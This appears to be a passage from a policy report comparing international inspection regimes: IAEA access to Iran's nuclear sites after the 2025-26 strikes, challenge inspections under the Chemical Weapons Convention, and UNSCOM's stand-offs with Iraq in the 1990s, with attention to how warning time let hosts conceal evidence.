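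Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in August. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Russia had insisted on this because its nuclear agreement with Iran required checks on the refuelling. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for further visits. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency then announced inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan, but Iran initially let inspectors into only one facility, a research reactor in Tehran. The agency had given 14 days' notice, far more than the rules require.

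Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding regular reports on its uranium. By February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into all of the 13 undamaged facilities except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material, but into none of the damaged ones. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February, and inspections stopped again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that Bushehr was the only facility inspectors visited between then and early June. It was again the only one they visited in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

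### The security argument and Iran's conditions

Iran's conditions for cooperating with the IAEA changed. In November 2025, it said any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. In February 2026, it told the agency that removing the threat of attack would create the conditions for further cooperation. By November 2026, it wanted the agency to condemn the attacks first, as Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reports. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had told the board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran did not regard this as a condemnation.

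Iran has a stronger security case for keeping inspectors out now than it did at Kalaye. Inspectors' reports can help an attacker find a target or see what survived an earlier strike. Fetter and Garwin saw a similar danger in revealing the positions of mobile missiles. Najafi argues that safe access is impossible while the threats persist, and that the IAEA accepted this when it withdrew its own staff. He also says that the law of treaties allows a state to suspend an obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to fulfil. *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, has said that Iran has no objection to letting inspectors in as it did before the war, and that its refusal has nothing to do with secrecy.

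Grossi replied to Iran in February 2026 that its duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats". The four Western powers on the board made a more practical objection, noting that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to access and that his inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

The dispute over the Isfahan enrichment plant tests Iran's argument. On 18 February 2026, the IAEA offered to start by examining the plant's design information at Iran's nuclear headquarters in Tehran, which would not have required inspectors to enter a bombed site. The meeting had not taken place when the war resumed ten days later. Concern for inspectors' safety does not explain why Iran withheld the documents, although fear of revealing a target might. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about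 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. FDD, a Washington think tank critical of Iran, calls this the first such referral in 20 years and expects China and Russia to oppose new penalties (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

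### The missing uranium

The IAEA's last full estimate of Iran's enriched uranium gas is for 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began.

| Enrichment | Uranium in gas form |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20 per cent | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the 60 per cent material. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms whose loss the IAEA aims to detect within a month. By December 2026, inspectors had not checked it for nearly 18 months. The agency says it can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile, or confirm whether enrichment has stopped. It has also lost track of Iran's centrifuges, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them.

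By February 2026, satellite photographs had shown the IAEA regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles might have been clearing rubble or carrying cylinders away.

Swipe sampling would be of limited help in accounting for the stock. If inspectors return and find particles of 60 per cent uranium in the tunnels, they will learn only what Iran had already declared. They will still have to find and weigh the cylinders, each of which a truck can move in an afternoon.

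## Chemical weapons: the challenge inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Under Article IX, any member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the suspected state's territory, whether or not the site is declared. That state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing. It learns which site they want to see at least 12 hours before they land, so it can have five days' warning, whereas Iran could keep nuclear inspectors waiting for years. No state had requested a challenge inspection when Greengarden published *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* in 2020.

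### From "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit weapons stores and chemical plants that members have declared. A state secretly making nerve agent would be unlikely to declare the plant, so the negotiators added challenge inspections to cover undeclared sites.

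The original proposal for challenge inspections was stricter. In April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that provided for inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, which became known as "anytime, anywhere" inspections. After the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987, the United States had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at its own bases and weapons laboratories. By 1991 it was proposing longer delays and more limits on access.

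Britain explored a compromise by holding trial inspections at its own government sites, mainly to work out how to protect military and intelligence secrets. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports one lesson that a British official presented to an expert workshop: the owner of even the most sensitive building can offer some form of access if the staff prepare it carefully. Inspections could therefore still take place "anywhere", but allowing time for that preparation meant giving up much of the "anytime".

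The United States also wanted the treaty to respect its constitution, which protects people and companies from unreasonable searches. According to a chapter by the lawyer Masahiko Asada in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006), the country was among the most vocal supporters of a clause that lets states take constitutional limits on searches into account. The US government must get a separate warrant for each owner of an American site who refuses entry.

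Chemical companies had trade secrets to protect, mostly in research laboratories and pilot plants, and developing countries worried about the burden on their industry. In 1989, Britain proposed an additional "ad hoc inspection" that a state could request without accusing anyone of a breach. Developing countries rejected it, partly because they did not want more inspectors in their factories. The convention therefore has no intermediate option between routine inspections and challenge inspections.

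### The clock

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets the notice periods. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The request must name the accused country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. The requesting state can withhold the site's location until the Director-General has to give it to the accused country, 12 hours before the inspection team arrives.

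After the landing, the two sides settle the perimeter of the area to be inspected. If the host dislikes the one in the request, it has 24 hours to propose another, but Part X requires the alternative to contain the whole of the requested area. The host can therefore only enlarge the site. It might do so to keep inspectors further from a secret building while they wait outside, or to give them more ground to search. Greengarden supposes that Syria would have offered a narrower perimeter, which Part X does not allow.

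If the two sides still disagree after 24 hours, the host must take the team to the perimeter the host proposed by hour 36. If they don't reach agreement there within another 72 hours, the host's perimeter becomes final. The table shows the latest time for each step, in hours from landing, if the host gets the minimum notice.

| Step | Undeclared site | Declared weapons store, weapons factory or chemical plant | Declared weapons-development site |
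|---|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | 12 hours before landing | 12 hours before landing | 12 hours before landing |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| Team gets access | 108 | 27 | 36 |
| Total warning | 120 hours | 39 hours | 48 hours |

The limits are shorter for declared sites because the boundary is usually already on file and the staff expect inspectors. At most of these sites, the host has only three hours for the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan. Managers of an undeclared site may never have met an inspector. Tucker notes that the government may need time to find out who owns the site, obtain a usable map and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. These needs are reasonable, but allowing time for them gives the longest warning to the sites where a state is most likely to hide a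 violation.

The host is supposed to provide access "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. But the US Department of Defense regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right, according to Tucker, who calls this view controversial.

The true warning time could easily exceed five days. If the accused state sits on the Executive Council, it presumably receives the request when the other members do. If not, Tucker's experts thought it would probably hear from a member or notice the preparations. The OPCW has no aircraft and may have to apply for visas and book 30 seats on commercial flights. The request does not have to give the location, but a government with only one secret nerve-agent plant can guess it.

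A state that asks for an explanation before it demands an inspection could triple the warning it gives. The convention encourages members to ask first, and the state that receives the question has up to ten days to answer. The requesting state can skip this step, but Tucker reports that many governments would take that as "a slap in the face".

### Who watches the gates

Part X has no movement restrictions like those in the missile treaties. It relies on records of what leaves, and later on searches.

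With the minimum notice, the host learns the location of the inspection 12 hours before the team lands, and its duty to record departing vehicles begins 12 hours after the landing. The host does not have to log a truck that leaves during those 24 hours. A satellite might photograph the truck, but cloud or a covered loading bay could hide what it was carrying.

From hour 12, the host must record every vehicle that leaves by land, air or water, using traffic logs, photographs or video. The host can keep these records itself, and if it is smuggling out nerve agent, it has a reason to omit some trucks. Tucker writes that the OPCW considers the procedure "utterly lacking in credibility". A host that wants to appear honest can let a few inspectors go ahead to watch the gates, but the host is also allowed to keep the whole team at the airport until the last flight has landed and its officials have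 examined every piece of equipment, which takes four to six hours.

Independent exit monitoring begins when the team reaches the perimeter, which may be 48 hours after the host learned the location. Inspectors can then photograph traffic at the exits and search departing vehicles, though the host can negotiate limits on the search. They cannot search people, private passenger cars or anything that enters the site.

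During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This made sense for finding bulk chemicals, but a chemist could have taken laboratory notebooks out in an unchecked car.

The team can also take samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Asada considers this particularly useful because it is difficult to make chemical weapons without releasing telltale substances. Such samples are less likely to reveal a store of sealed shells.

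None of these measures restricts movement inside the perimeter. For up to 120 hours, the host can move things between buildings without passing an inspector, and a larger perimeter gives it more places to put them.

### What managed access allows

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but it may protect national security and commercial secrets. Part X lists some of the ways it can do this, such as removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment and logging off computers. The host can also ask the inspectors to analyse samples only for the presence or absence of chemicals on the convention's lists and the substances they break down into.

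If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld does not violate the treaty. The host might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Tucker gives the example of a pilot plant where one inspector walks through while the others wait at the door.

Removing papers is the first measure on the list, and a host could also use it to hide production records. Inspectors can try to compensate by comparing the records that remain, such as purchase orders, overtime sheets and invoices. A plant that bought far more of an ingredient than its declared products need would raise suspicion. But this comparison takes time and fluency in the language. At a trial inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

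Under random selective access, the host opens only some of its buildings or rooms, and the inspectors pick which ones. Tucker's experts discussed a fictional case where the host let inspectors choose five of the 15 rooms in a laboratory. If one room contained the evidence, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of choosing it. Some of the experts thought this was a misuse of the technique, because rooms in a laboratory serve different purposes. Several thought the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing.

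Random selection works better for a row of identical storage bunkers. Suppose a base has 40 bunkers, four of them contain chemical shells, and the inspectors may open ten. The chance that they open at least one of the four is

1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31) ≈ 70 per cent

If the host has time to move all the shells into one bunker, the chance drops to ten in 40, or 25 per cent. The exit monitors would not see this, since nothing would leave the base. New START's warhead counts were harder to defeat this way because the freeze also covered work inside the base.

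### Whether five days is enough to clean a site

Asada cites the arms control expert Michael Krepon, who acknowledged in 1992 that 120 hours might seem long but argued that evidence of chemical weapons production is very hard to remove. He wrote that modern instruments could find traces of an agent in the production vessel even after extensive cleaning. Other experts agreed. Asada accepts the point but adds that inspectors must be able to reach the vessel, which depends on managed access.

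Battlefield research also suggests that some residues last for years. Greengarden describes a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in northern Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, but it reacts with wood, cloth and concrete and can leave compounds that inspectors may find later. However, these traces came from attacks, and nobody had scrubbed the village. The Kalaye workshop in Iran, where uranium particles survived renovation, may be the better comparison for a cleaned factory.

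The residue is hard to find because a challenge inspection lasts only 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. Tucker reports an OPCW estimate that a team can collect and analyse at most two soil or wipe samples, three liquid samples and two waste-water samples on site. The team needs four to six hours to set up its laboratory, and it should take its samples at least 48 hours before the end to be sure of getting the results in time. That leaves about a day and a half to choose up to seven places to sample in what may be a very large factory.

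The host can also insist on "blinding" software, which hides part of each result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, the chemist learns only whether a sample contains one of the most dangerous listed chemicals. An agent not on the convention's lists will not appear, so the team would have to send a suspicious sample to an outside laboratory.

Even so, five days is probably too short to clean a production site reliably if the inspectors know which building they want. The host could replace the contaminated vessel instead of washing it, perhaps during the unrecorded first day, but it would then have to explain a gap in the pipework or a suspiciously new tank. Traces might also remain in the drains.

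A munitions store is much easier to clear. Intact shells leave little residue, and the staff only have to load them onto trucks. If a truck carrying ten tonnes left every half hour, the host could remove 480 tonnes in the 24 hours before the records begin. A large convoy might show up on satellite photographs, but a small stock would not need one. Asada mentions that the US Senate considered, then dropped, a condition that treated one tonne of chemical agent, which a single truck could carry, as a militarily significant amount.

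A laboratory's products and papers are easier still to remove. A few grams of agent and a set of notebooks fit in a private car, which inspectors may not search at any stage. Benches and ventilation hoods might keep some traces, but the convention allows small-scale work with the same chemicals for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, so a positive sample would not always prove a violation.

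Trial inspections provide only limited evidence, because a trial cannot easily reproduce a government determined to hide a real weapons programme. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had each held at least one by 2002, usually with about ten inspectors. The trials were good practice for negotiating access and keeping secrets. Britain advised inspectors to look for anomalies and ask the host to explain them. Tucker's experts also thought that inspectors in a real inspection would be much more likely to find anomalies than filled shells.

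### Why no state has asked

Governments have publicly accused others of violating the convention without then requesting a challenge inspection. At the convention's first review conference in 2003, the United States said it believed Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical weapon, and it also named Sudan. Cuba has accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay.

The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. But stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes out of 41, so a requesting state with a few reliable allies is unlikely to be blocked. Members who abstain or are absent in effect support the inspection, as do the requesting and accused states, which may not vote. Greengarden counted 12 members who would probably have supported an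 inspection of Syria in 2018, one more than necessary.

An inspection that finds nothing is a more serious worry. After five days' warning, clean samples from a munitions store are weak evidence of innocence, for the same reason as clean soil from a demolished site in Iran. The accused government would still present them as proof. Asada suggests this could make it harder for a country such as the United States to justify acting alone against a state it still suspected. A guilty host might also refuse entry altogether. Tucker's experts expected a violator to do this if the site contained filled munitions, because refusing would do it less political damage than being caught.

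The requesting state must also supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. It does not have to identify its sources, but a detailed request may reveal that it has an informant or can intercept certain telephone calls. Tucker's experts assumed that anything the Council received would leak. A vague request protects the source but leaves inspectors without a particular building to look for, when they have time to take only a few samples. Greengarden argues that this problem was smaller in Syria, where thousands of videos of victims were public. But those videos were evidence of attacks, and would not necessarily have shown where the weapons were.

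A state that requests an inspection also risks retaliation. When the United States accused Iran in 2003, Iran replied that the United States was violating the convention. Had Iran then requested an inspection of an American base, a 1998 American law would have let the president refuse it if it might threaten national security. The convention gives no such right, so refusing on those grounds would have put the United States in breach. Greengarden recommends that several states make a request together, so that the accused has no single state to retaliate against.

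Finally, governments usually have less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and reports of further chemical attacks followed in 2014. The OPCW responded by creating two special teams, one to investigate the attacks and one to check Syria's declaration (Trapp, 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Both teams worked with the Syrian government's consent, which got inspectors into the country but made their work depend on what Syria, and later Russia, would support.

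The Executive Council had also given the OPCW a stronger power in September 2013. If any member identified a site as part of Syria's weapons programme, inspectors were to go there as soon as possible unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such a visit. No state used this power either, which suggests that governments held back for reasons other than the blocking vote. Trapp thinks they feared the political risks and worried that a failed inspection might damage the procedure itself.

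The consent-based approach could be much slower than a challenge inspection. In November 2016, the Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a Syrian research centre near Damascus. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Syria cited security and postponed the visit, so the inspectors arrived on 25 February, 37 days after the first notice. They did not see every area. Greengarden points out that Syria had time to move any chlorine cylinders, though there is no proof that it did. Inspectors who returned in November found no sign of a violation. The following April, the United States, Britain and France hit the centre with 76 missiles.

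A challenge inspection would have limited Syria's warning to about five days if it had obeyed the rules. But Syria might have obstructed the team, and fighting could have kept the inspectors away even if Syria had cooperated.

### Whether an unused right still deters

Some experts see the lack of requests as a success. Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, wrote in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (2013) that 16 years without a request reflected mutual trust among the members. The right to inspect might also have deterred violations, but there would be no record of them.

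Gade's reading was easier to defend in 2013 than it is now. Greengarden describes Syria's later use of chlorine as the first documented case of a member using chemical weapons. The threat of a challenge inspection did not prevent that. It may have had more effect on governments with more to lose from exposure, but the absence of requests doesn't show that it did, because governments would also request no inspections if they thought the procedure was useless.

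The chance that a challenge inspection will detect a violation is the chance that some state requests one multiplied by the chance that the inspectors then find the violation. Suppose an inspection would expose half of all violations, but states request one in only 5 per cent of cases. The chance of detection is then 2.5 per cent. By the deterrence formula given earlier in the report, the threat of inspection deters cheating only if the cheater would lose more than 39 times what it hopes to gain if caught. If states requested inspections in half of all cases, the loss would only have to be more than three times the gain. That increase in requests would raise the chance of detection tenfold, whereas shortening the warning could at most double it.

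Britain has made a similar argument for using challenge inspections regularly, so that a request no longer looks like a diplomatic crisis. Tucker's experts thought one or two inspections a year would be healthy. India objected that entering someone else's house should not become routine, and warned that states could abuse the right to request inspections. Asada proposes starting with a request to inspect a friendly country over a technical question, which would offend nobody. South Africa suggested in 2000 a less political type of inspection for clearing up uncertainties, much like the complementary access nuclear inspectors have under the Additional Protocol.

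The procedure may make cheating harder even if nobody requests an inspection. Britain has pointed to the extra effort that a violator must put into concealment. A government that takes the threat of inspection seriously has to keep its secret stocks small enough to move quickly, or build a factory that its staff can clean or explain within five days. This makes a large weapons programme harder to run but does little to hinder a laboratory.

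## Iraq: what happened while inspectors waited

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, had the right to inspect any place in the country without notice. In practice, inspectors sometimes told Iraq where they were going, and Iraqi guards often kept them waiting at the gate for a few hours to several weeks. The delays gave Iraq time to burn papers or drive equipment away, but they did not always help, because inspectors and aircraft could watch a site from outside.

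### Rights that Iraq did not negotiate

Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find them and supervise their destruction. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear programme, but UNSCOM chose the undeclared sites that nuclear inspectors would visit.

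UN officials set out the inspectors' powers in a proposed exchange of letters. Iraq rejected the draft as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted it on 14 May under heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. Under its terms, inspectors could go anywhere, take samples, keep documents, interview staff and fly over the country, and Iraq had no right to refuse them. In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, calls this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented.

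UNSCOM had none of the site lists, quotas and waiting periods that limit inspectors under negotiated treaties. But Iraq had lost a war and got no reciprocal right to inspect anyone else. It cooperated mainly because it wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions and feared more bombing. Iraqi soldiers still controlled the gates, so immediate access depended on the Security Council's willingness to enforce it.

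### Notice that the inspectors gave

In the early inspections of 1991, UNSCOM teams often named a site 24 hours before inspecting it, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the American-led invasion of 2003. Iraqi officials could use the day to remove material, then bring it back after the inspectors left. Bases inspected under New START had about as much notice, but the freeze and the shared database limited what they could do with it. UNSCOM in 1991 had only Iraq's own declarations to compare with what it found, and those were false.

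Iraq also had about six weeks between the resolution and the first nuclear inspection in mid-May. By then, nearly all the records at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, had disappeared, and crews had cleared away much of what remained after the bombing. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) reports that the clearing continued after the first team left. By the time the second team arrived in June, Iraq had razed two buildings, which turned out to be of particular interest, and levelled the ground.

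At nearby Al Hamath, crews had spent weeks removing equipment from two undamaged buildings, stripping them to the walls and taking out sections of the concrete floor. They left the heavy electrical connections and water-cooling points that the equipment had needed, along with two large cranes. One crane carried the name of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, and one was strongly magnetized. Iraq said the site was for maintaining trucks, then said it was a machine shop, but the inspectors concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there for enriching uranium.

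UNSCOM later became more careful about giving notice but could not always avoid it. Inspectors needed a helicopter to reach sites far from Baghdad, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' warning so that it could stand down its air defences. The inspectors tried to hide their destination by reserving a large block of airspace. Iraq still learned which region to worry about, and if it had only one secret site there, it could guess where they were going.

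UNSCOM deliberately gave up surprise in one case, when checking that Iraq was not converting its permitted missiles to fly further or carry chemical or biological agents. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) explains that the commission sent at most three teams a year for these checks, to respect Iraq's defence concerns. It gave Iraq ten days' notice of which missiles it wanted to see and let Iraq choose where to present them. Each missile carried a tamper-proof tag, so although a crew might undo a modification in ten days, it could not restore a broken tag. Fourteen annual checks found no banned changes.

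The choice of missiles to tag was the weak point, because UNSCOM had at first agreed to leave out a type of anti-aircraft missile. After August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had secretly modified some of these missiles to hit targets on the ground. UNSCOM tagged them in 1996.

### Abu Ghraib and Fallujah, June 1991

The most productive stand-off came within weeks of the first inspection. American intelligence had told the IAEA and UNSCOM that Iraq was storing equipment from a secret uranium enrichment programme at an army barracks in Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. The equipment included parts of calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes using electromagnets, some of them 4.5 metres across.

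On 23 June, Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors into the barracks. The site was busy, even though it was the Muslim holiday of Eid. They refused again on 25 June. The American delegate told the Security Council that the team at one point had to step aside so that heavy moving equipment could drive in. When Iraq finally opened the gate on 26 June, the equipment was gone. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) records the French delegate's complaint that evening that "four days were lost", during which Iraq could have eliminated traces of banned work.

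The delay gave Iraq far more time than it needed to load the trucks, so it was able to move the magnets out of Abu Ghraib. But they were too big to hide on the road. According to Tucker, American satellites helped UNSCOM's headquarters follow the trucks to a military transport base in Fallujah, and headquarters sent the location to the inspectors over a secure link.

The team arrived early on 28 June, and guards again refused it entry. David Kay, who had taken over as chief inspector two days before, asked that no vehicles or equipment move. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991) condemned the Iraqi military for ignoring this request. Trucks carrying the equipment drove out of the base. The inspectors chased and photographed them, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM,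 said the inspectors had seen the trucks loaded with the material they wanted to inspect, according to *United Nations Report, Friday, June 28* (1991).

The Security Council sent Ekeus, the IAEA's director general Hans Blix and a senior UN disarmament official to Baghdad two days later. According to their report, the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991* (1991), Iraqi ministers said in Iraq's defence that they had received too little notice, that officials were hard to reach on a religious holiday and that the war had damaged communications. The delegation replied that it would always give appropriate notice, but that inspectors had a right to see movable objects with little or no warning. It added that Iraqi crews had worked at the site on 23 June despite the holiday.

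Iraq then invited the inspectors into the Fallujah base on 1 and 2 July. The equipment they were shown did not include what they had photographed. The head of Iraq's atomic energy commission insisted that the country had never had an enrichment programme.

On 7 July, Iraq declared a large uranium enrichment programme, admitting to substantial work on calutrons and some work on three other methods, including centrifuges. Inspectors spent the next 11 days recovering and listing calutron parts that the army had scattered and partly destroyed. On 18 July, the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement (IAEA, *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations*, 1991).

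Fetter and Garwin had predicted that inspectors would catch a cheater by its delays and by convoys leaving through the back gate. In Iraq, the magnets lay on open trucks where specialists could recognize them, whereas photographs of a convoy often leave doubt about its load. The inspectors could not enter the building that held the evidence, but they had forced Iraq to move it onto a public road.

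Iraq also promised to let the inspectors stop and search moving vehicles. The missile treaties had allowed this only at the gates of a site during an inspection.

But Iraq also learned from the episode. On 30 June, it set up a committee under Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, to decide what to do with the banned items it still had. UNSCOM understood that the committee ordered many of them secretly destroyed that July, according to an UNSCOM account reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008). Iraq admitted the destruction only in March 1992 and said it had kept no records. Inspectors spent years digging up fragments to find out how much it had destroyed.

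### When the evidence was paper

Three months after Fallujah, nuclear inspectors found a large collection of documents on Iraq's attempt to build a bomb. Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, soldiers held the team in the car park for four days. The delay gained Iraq nothing, because the inspectors already had the papers. The team left with the papers after the Security Council threatened to enforce its resolutions.

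The order of events was less favourable to inspectors in July 1992, when the delay came before the search. UNSCOM had a tip that the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad held an archive on banned weapons, and Iraq refused to let inspectors in. Tucker describes a stand-off of 17 days, while the UN chronology of UNSCOM's work dates the refusal from 6 to 29 July. Iraq again gave way after a threat of force, but the inspectors found no archive. According to the chronology, what they saw was consistent with someone having removed items in the meantime. In a letter that the UN Security Council (1996) circulated four years later, Iraq said simply that the inspectors did not find what they had alleged was there. After a delay of more than two weeks, the absence of an archive was compatible with both accounts.

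Documents, which a host can destroy faster than other evidence, became more important to the inspectors after August 1995. That month Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then led UNSCOM to about 150 crates of hidden documents on his chicken farm. They showed that Iraq had deceived the inspectors for four years. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was keeping the more important files elsewhere and planned its next inspections mainly to find them.

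In March 1996, Iraq delayed an UNSCOM team at five sites, for up to 17 hours by the UN's count. The longest delay, which Tucker puts at 18 hours, was at the Ministry of Irrigation on 8 March. The 43 inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who went in or out, until Ekeus and Aziz agreed that some of the inspectors could search the building. They found a burning incinerator. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, said that every building has some kind of smoke coming out. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, conceded that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed.

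The chicken farm documents allow a rough estimate of how much paper staff can burn in that time. The Iraq Survey Group found that an Iraqi crew had orders to burn the whole collection and destroyed about a quarter of it in nearly two days, before new orders came to take the rest to the farm. If the 150 crates were the remaining three-quarters, the crew had burned about 50, or roughly one an hour. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had held some crates back, in which case the crew worked faster. At one crate an hour, staff could burn about 18 crates during an 18-hour delay, which would be enough to destroy a few cabinets of files they had already picked out, but not a ministry's archive.

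On 11 March, the same team waited 11 hours outside a Republican Guard barracks at Sarabadi, south-east of Baghdad. An American official said the suspected items there were launchers for banned Scud missiles. Iraq could not have burned a launcher in an incinerator, so the delay would have been of little use for hiding one if inspectors were watching every exit.

### The rules for "sensitive sites"

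In June 1996, UNSCOM asked to search five bases of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, for weapons parts and documents. Iraq declared the bases off-limits, citing national security, and aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters. On 12 June the Security Council demanded immediate access, and Iraq turned away another team the next day.

Ekeus reached an agreement with Aziz in Baghdad on 22 June. Iraq promised access to every site that UNSCOM wanted to inspect, according to Reuters' *Iraq agrees to grant United Nations arms experts immediate access* (1996). In return, UNSCOM accepted special procedures for entering places that Iraq called sensitive. Iraq was supposed to freeze movement inside such a site while the inspectors waited to go in. This was a form of managed access, which UNSCOM's original rights had not included.

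The US Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* gives two reasons for the concession. Ekeus was in a weak position because, before Hussein Kamel's defection, UNSCOM had essentially judged that Iraq had disarmed in every area except biological weapons. He also believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. Ekeus argued that UNSCOM gained from the deal because Iraq had promised to open any site and let inspectors sample documents unrelated to banned weapons. Inspectors could then compare a unit's ordinary paperwork with what it claimed not to have.

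According to the American note, Iraq later used the rules to delay and limit access to security buildings and ministries. The Independent reported that the first test came within a month, when Iraq blocked a team from a site outside Baghdad and the inspectors had to return to their base.

The freeze often failed as well. On 13 September 1997, an inspector in an UNSCOM helicopter tried to photograph vehicles moving inside a sensitive site, and an Iraqi officer on board manhandled him. Two days later, Iraq failed to stop movement at another site. On 17 September, inspectors had to wait outside a third site under rules they had agreed to. While waiting, they filmed staff moving files, burning documents and emptying bins of ash into a river.

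### From single gates to whole categories of site

Iraq soon went beyond delaying individual inspections. In September and October 1997, it kept inspectors out of three places because they were "presidential sites". In December, it told Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, that all presidential and "sovereign" sites were closed to UNSCOM, and by January it was refusing access to eight presidential sites.

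| Date | What Iraq closed | How long inspectors waited |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 1996 | Ministry of Irrigation | 17 or 18 hours |
| 11 March 1996 | Republican Guard barracks at Sarabadi | 11 hours |
| June 1996 | Five Republican Guard bases | Over a week, until the agreement of 22 June |
| July 1996 | A site outside Baghdad | The team turned back |
| November 1997 | All sites, after Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff | Nine days |
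| January 1998 | All the sites on one team's list | Iraq stopped the team after a day |
| Autumn 1997 to April 1998 | Presidential sites | About six months |

In November 1997, UNSCOM withdrew most of its staff rather than continue without its American inspectors. For nine days, only a few people stayed in Baghdad to look after UNSCOM's building and equipment. Iraq could move things between sites with little fear of meeting an inspector, so every site in the country had more warning than any treaty in this report provides for a short-notice inspection.

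The UN's secretary-general, Kofi Annan, settled the dispute over the presidential sites in person in February 1998. A UN survey team had mapped the eight sites the week before. Annan's agreement promised immediate and unrestricted access but also set up a special group and special procedures for these sites. Inspectors completed their first visits on 4 April, 40 days after he signed it. By then Iraq had known the exact places for months. The visits established that inspectors could enter the sites, but they were almost useless as a search for documents or other items small enough to move by car.

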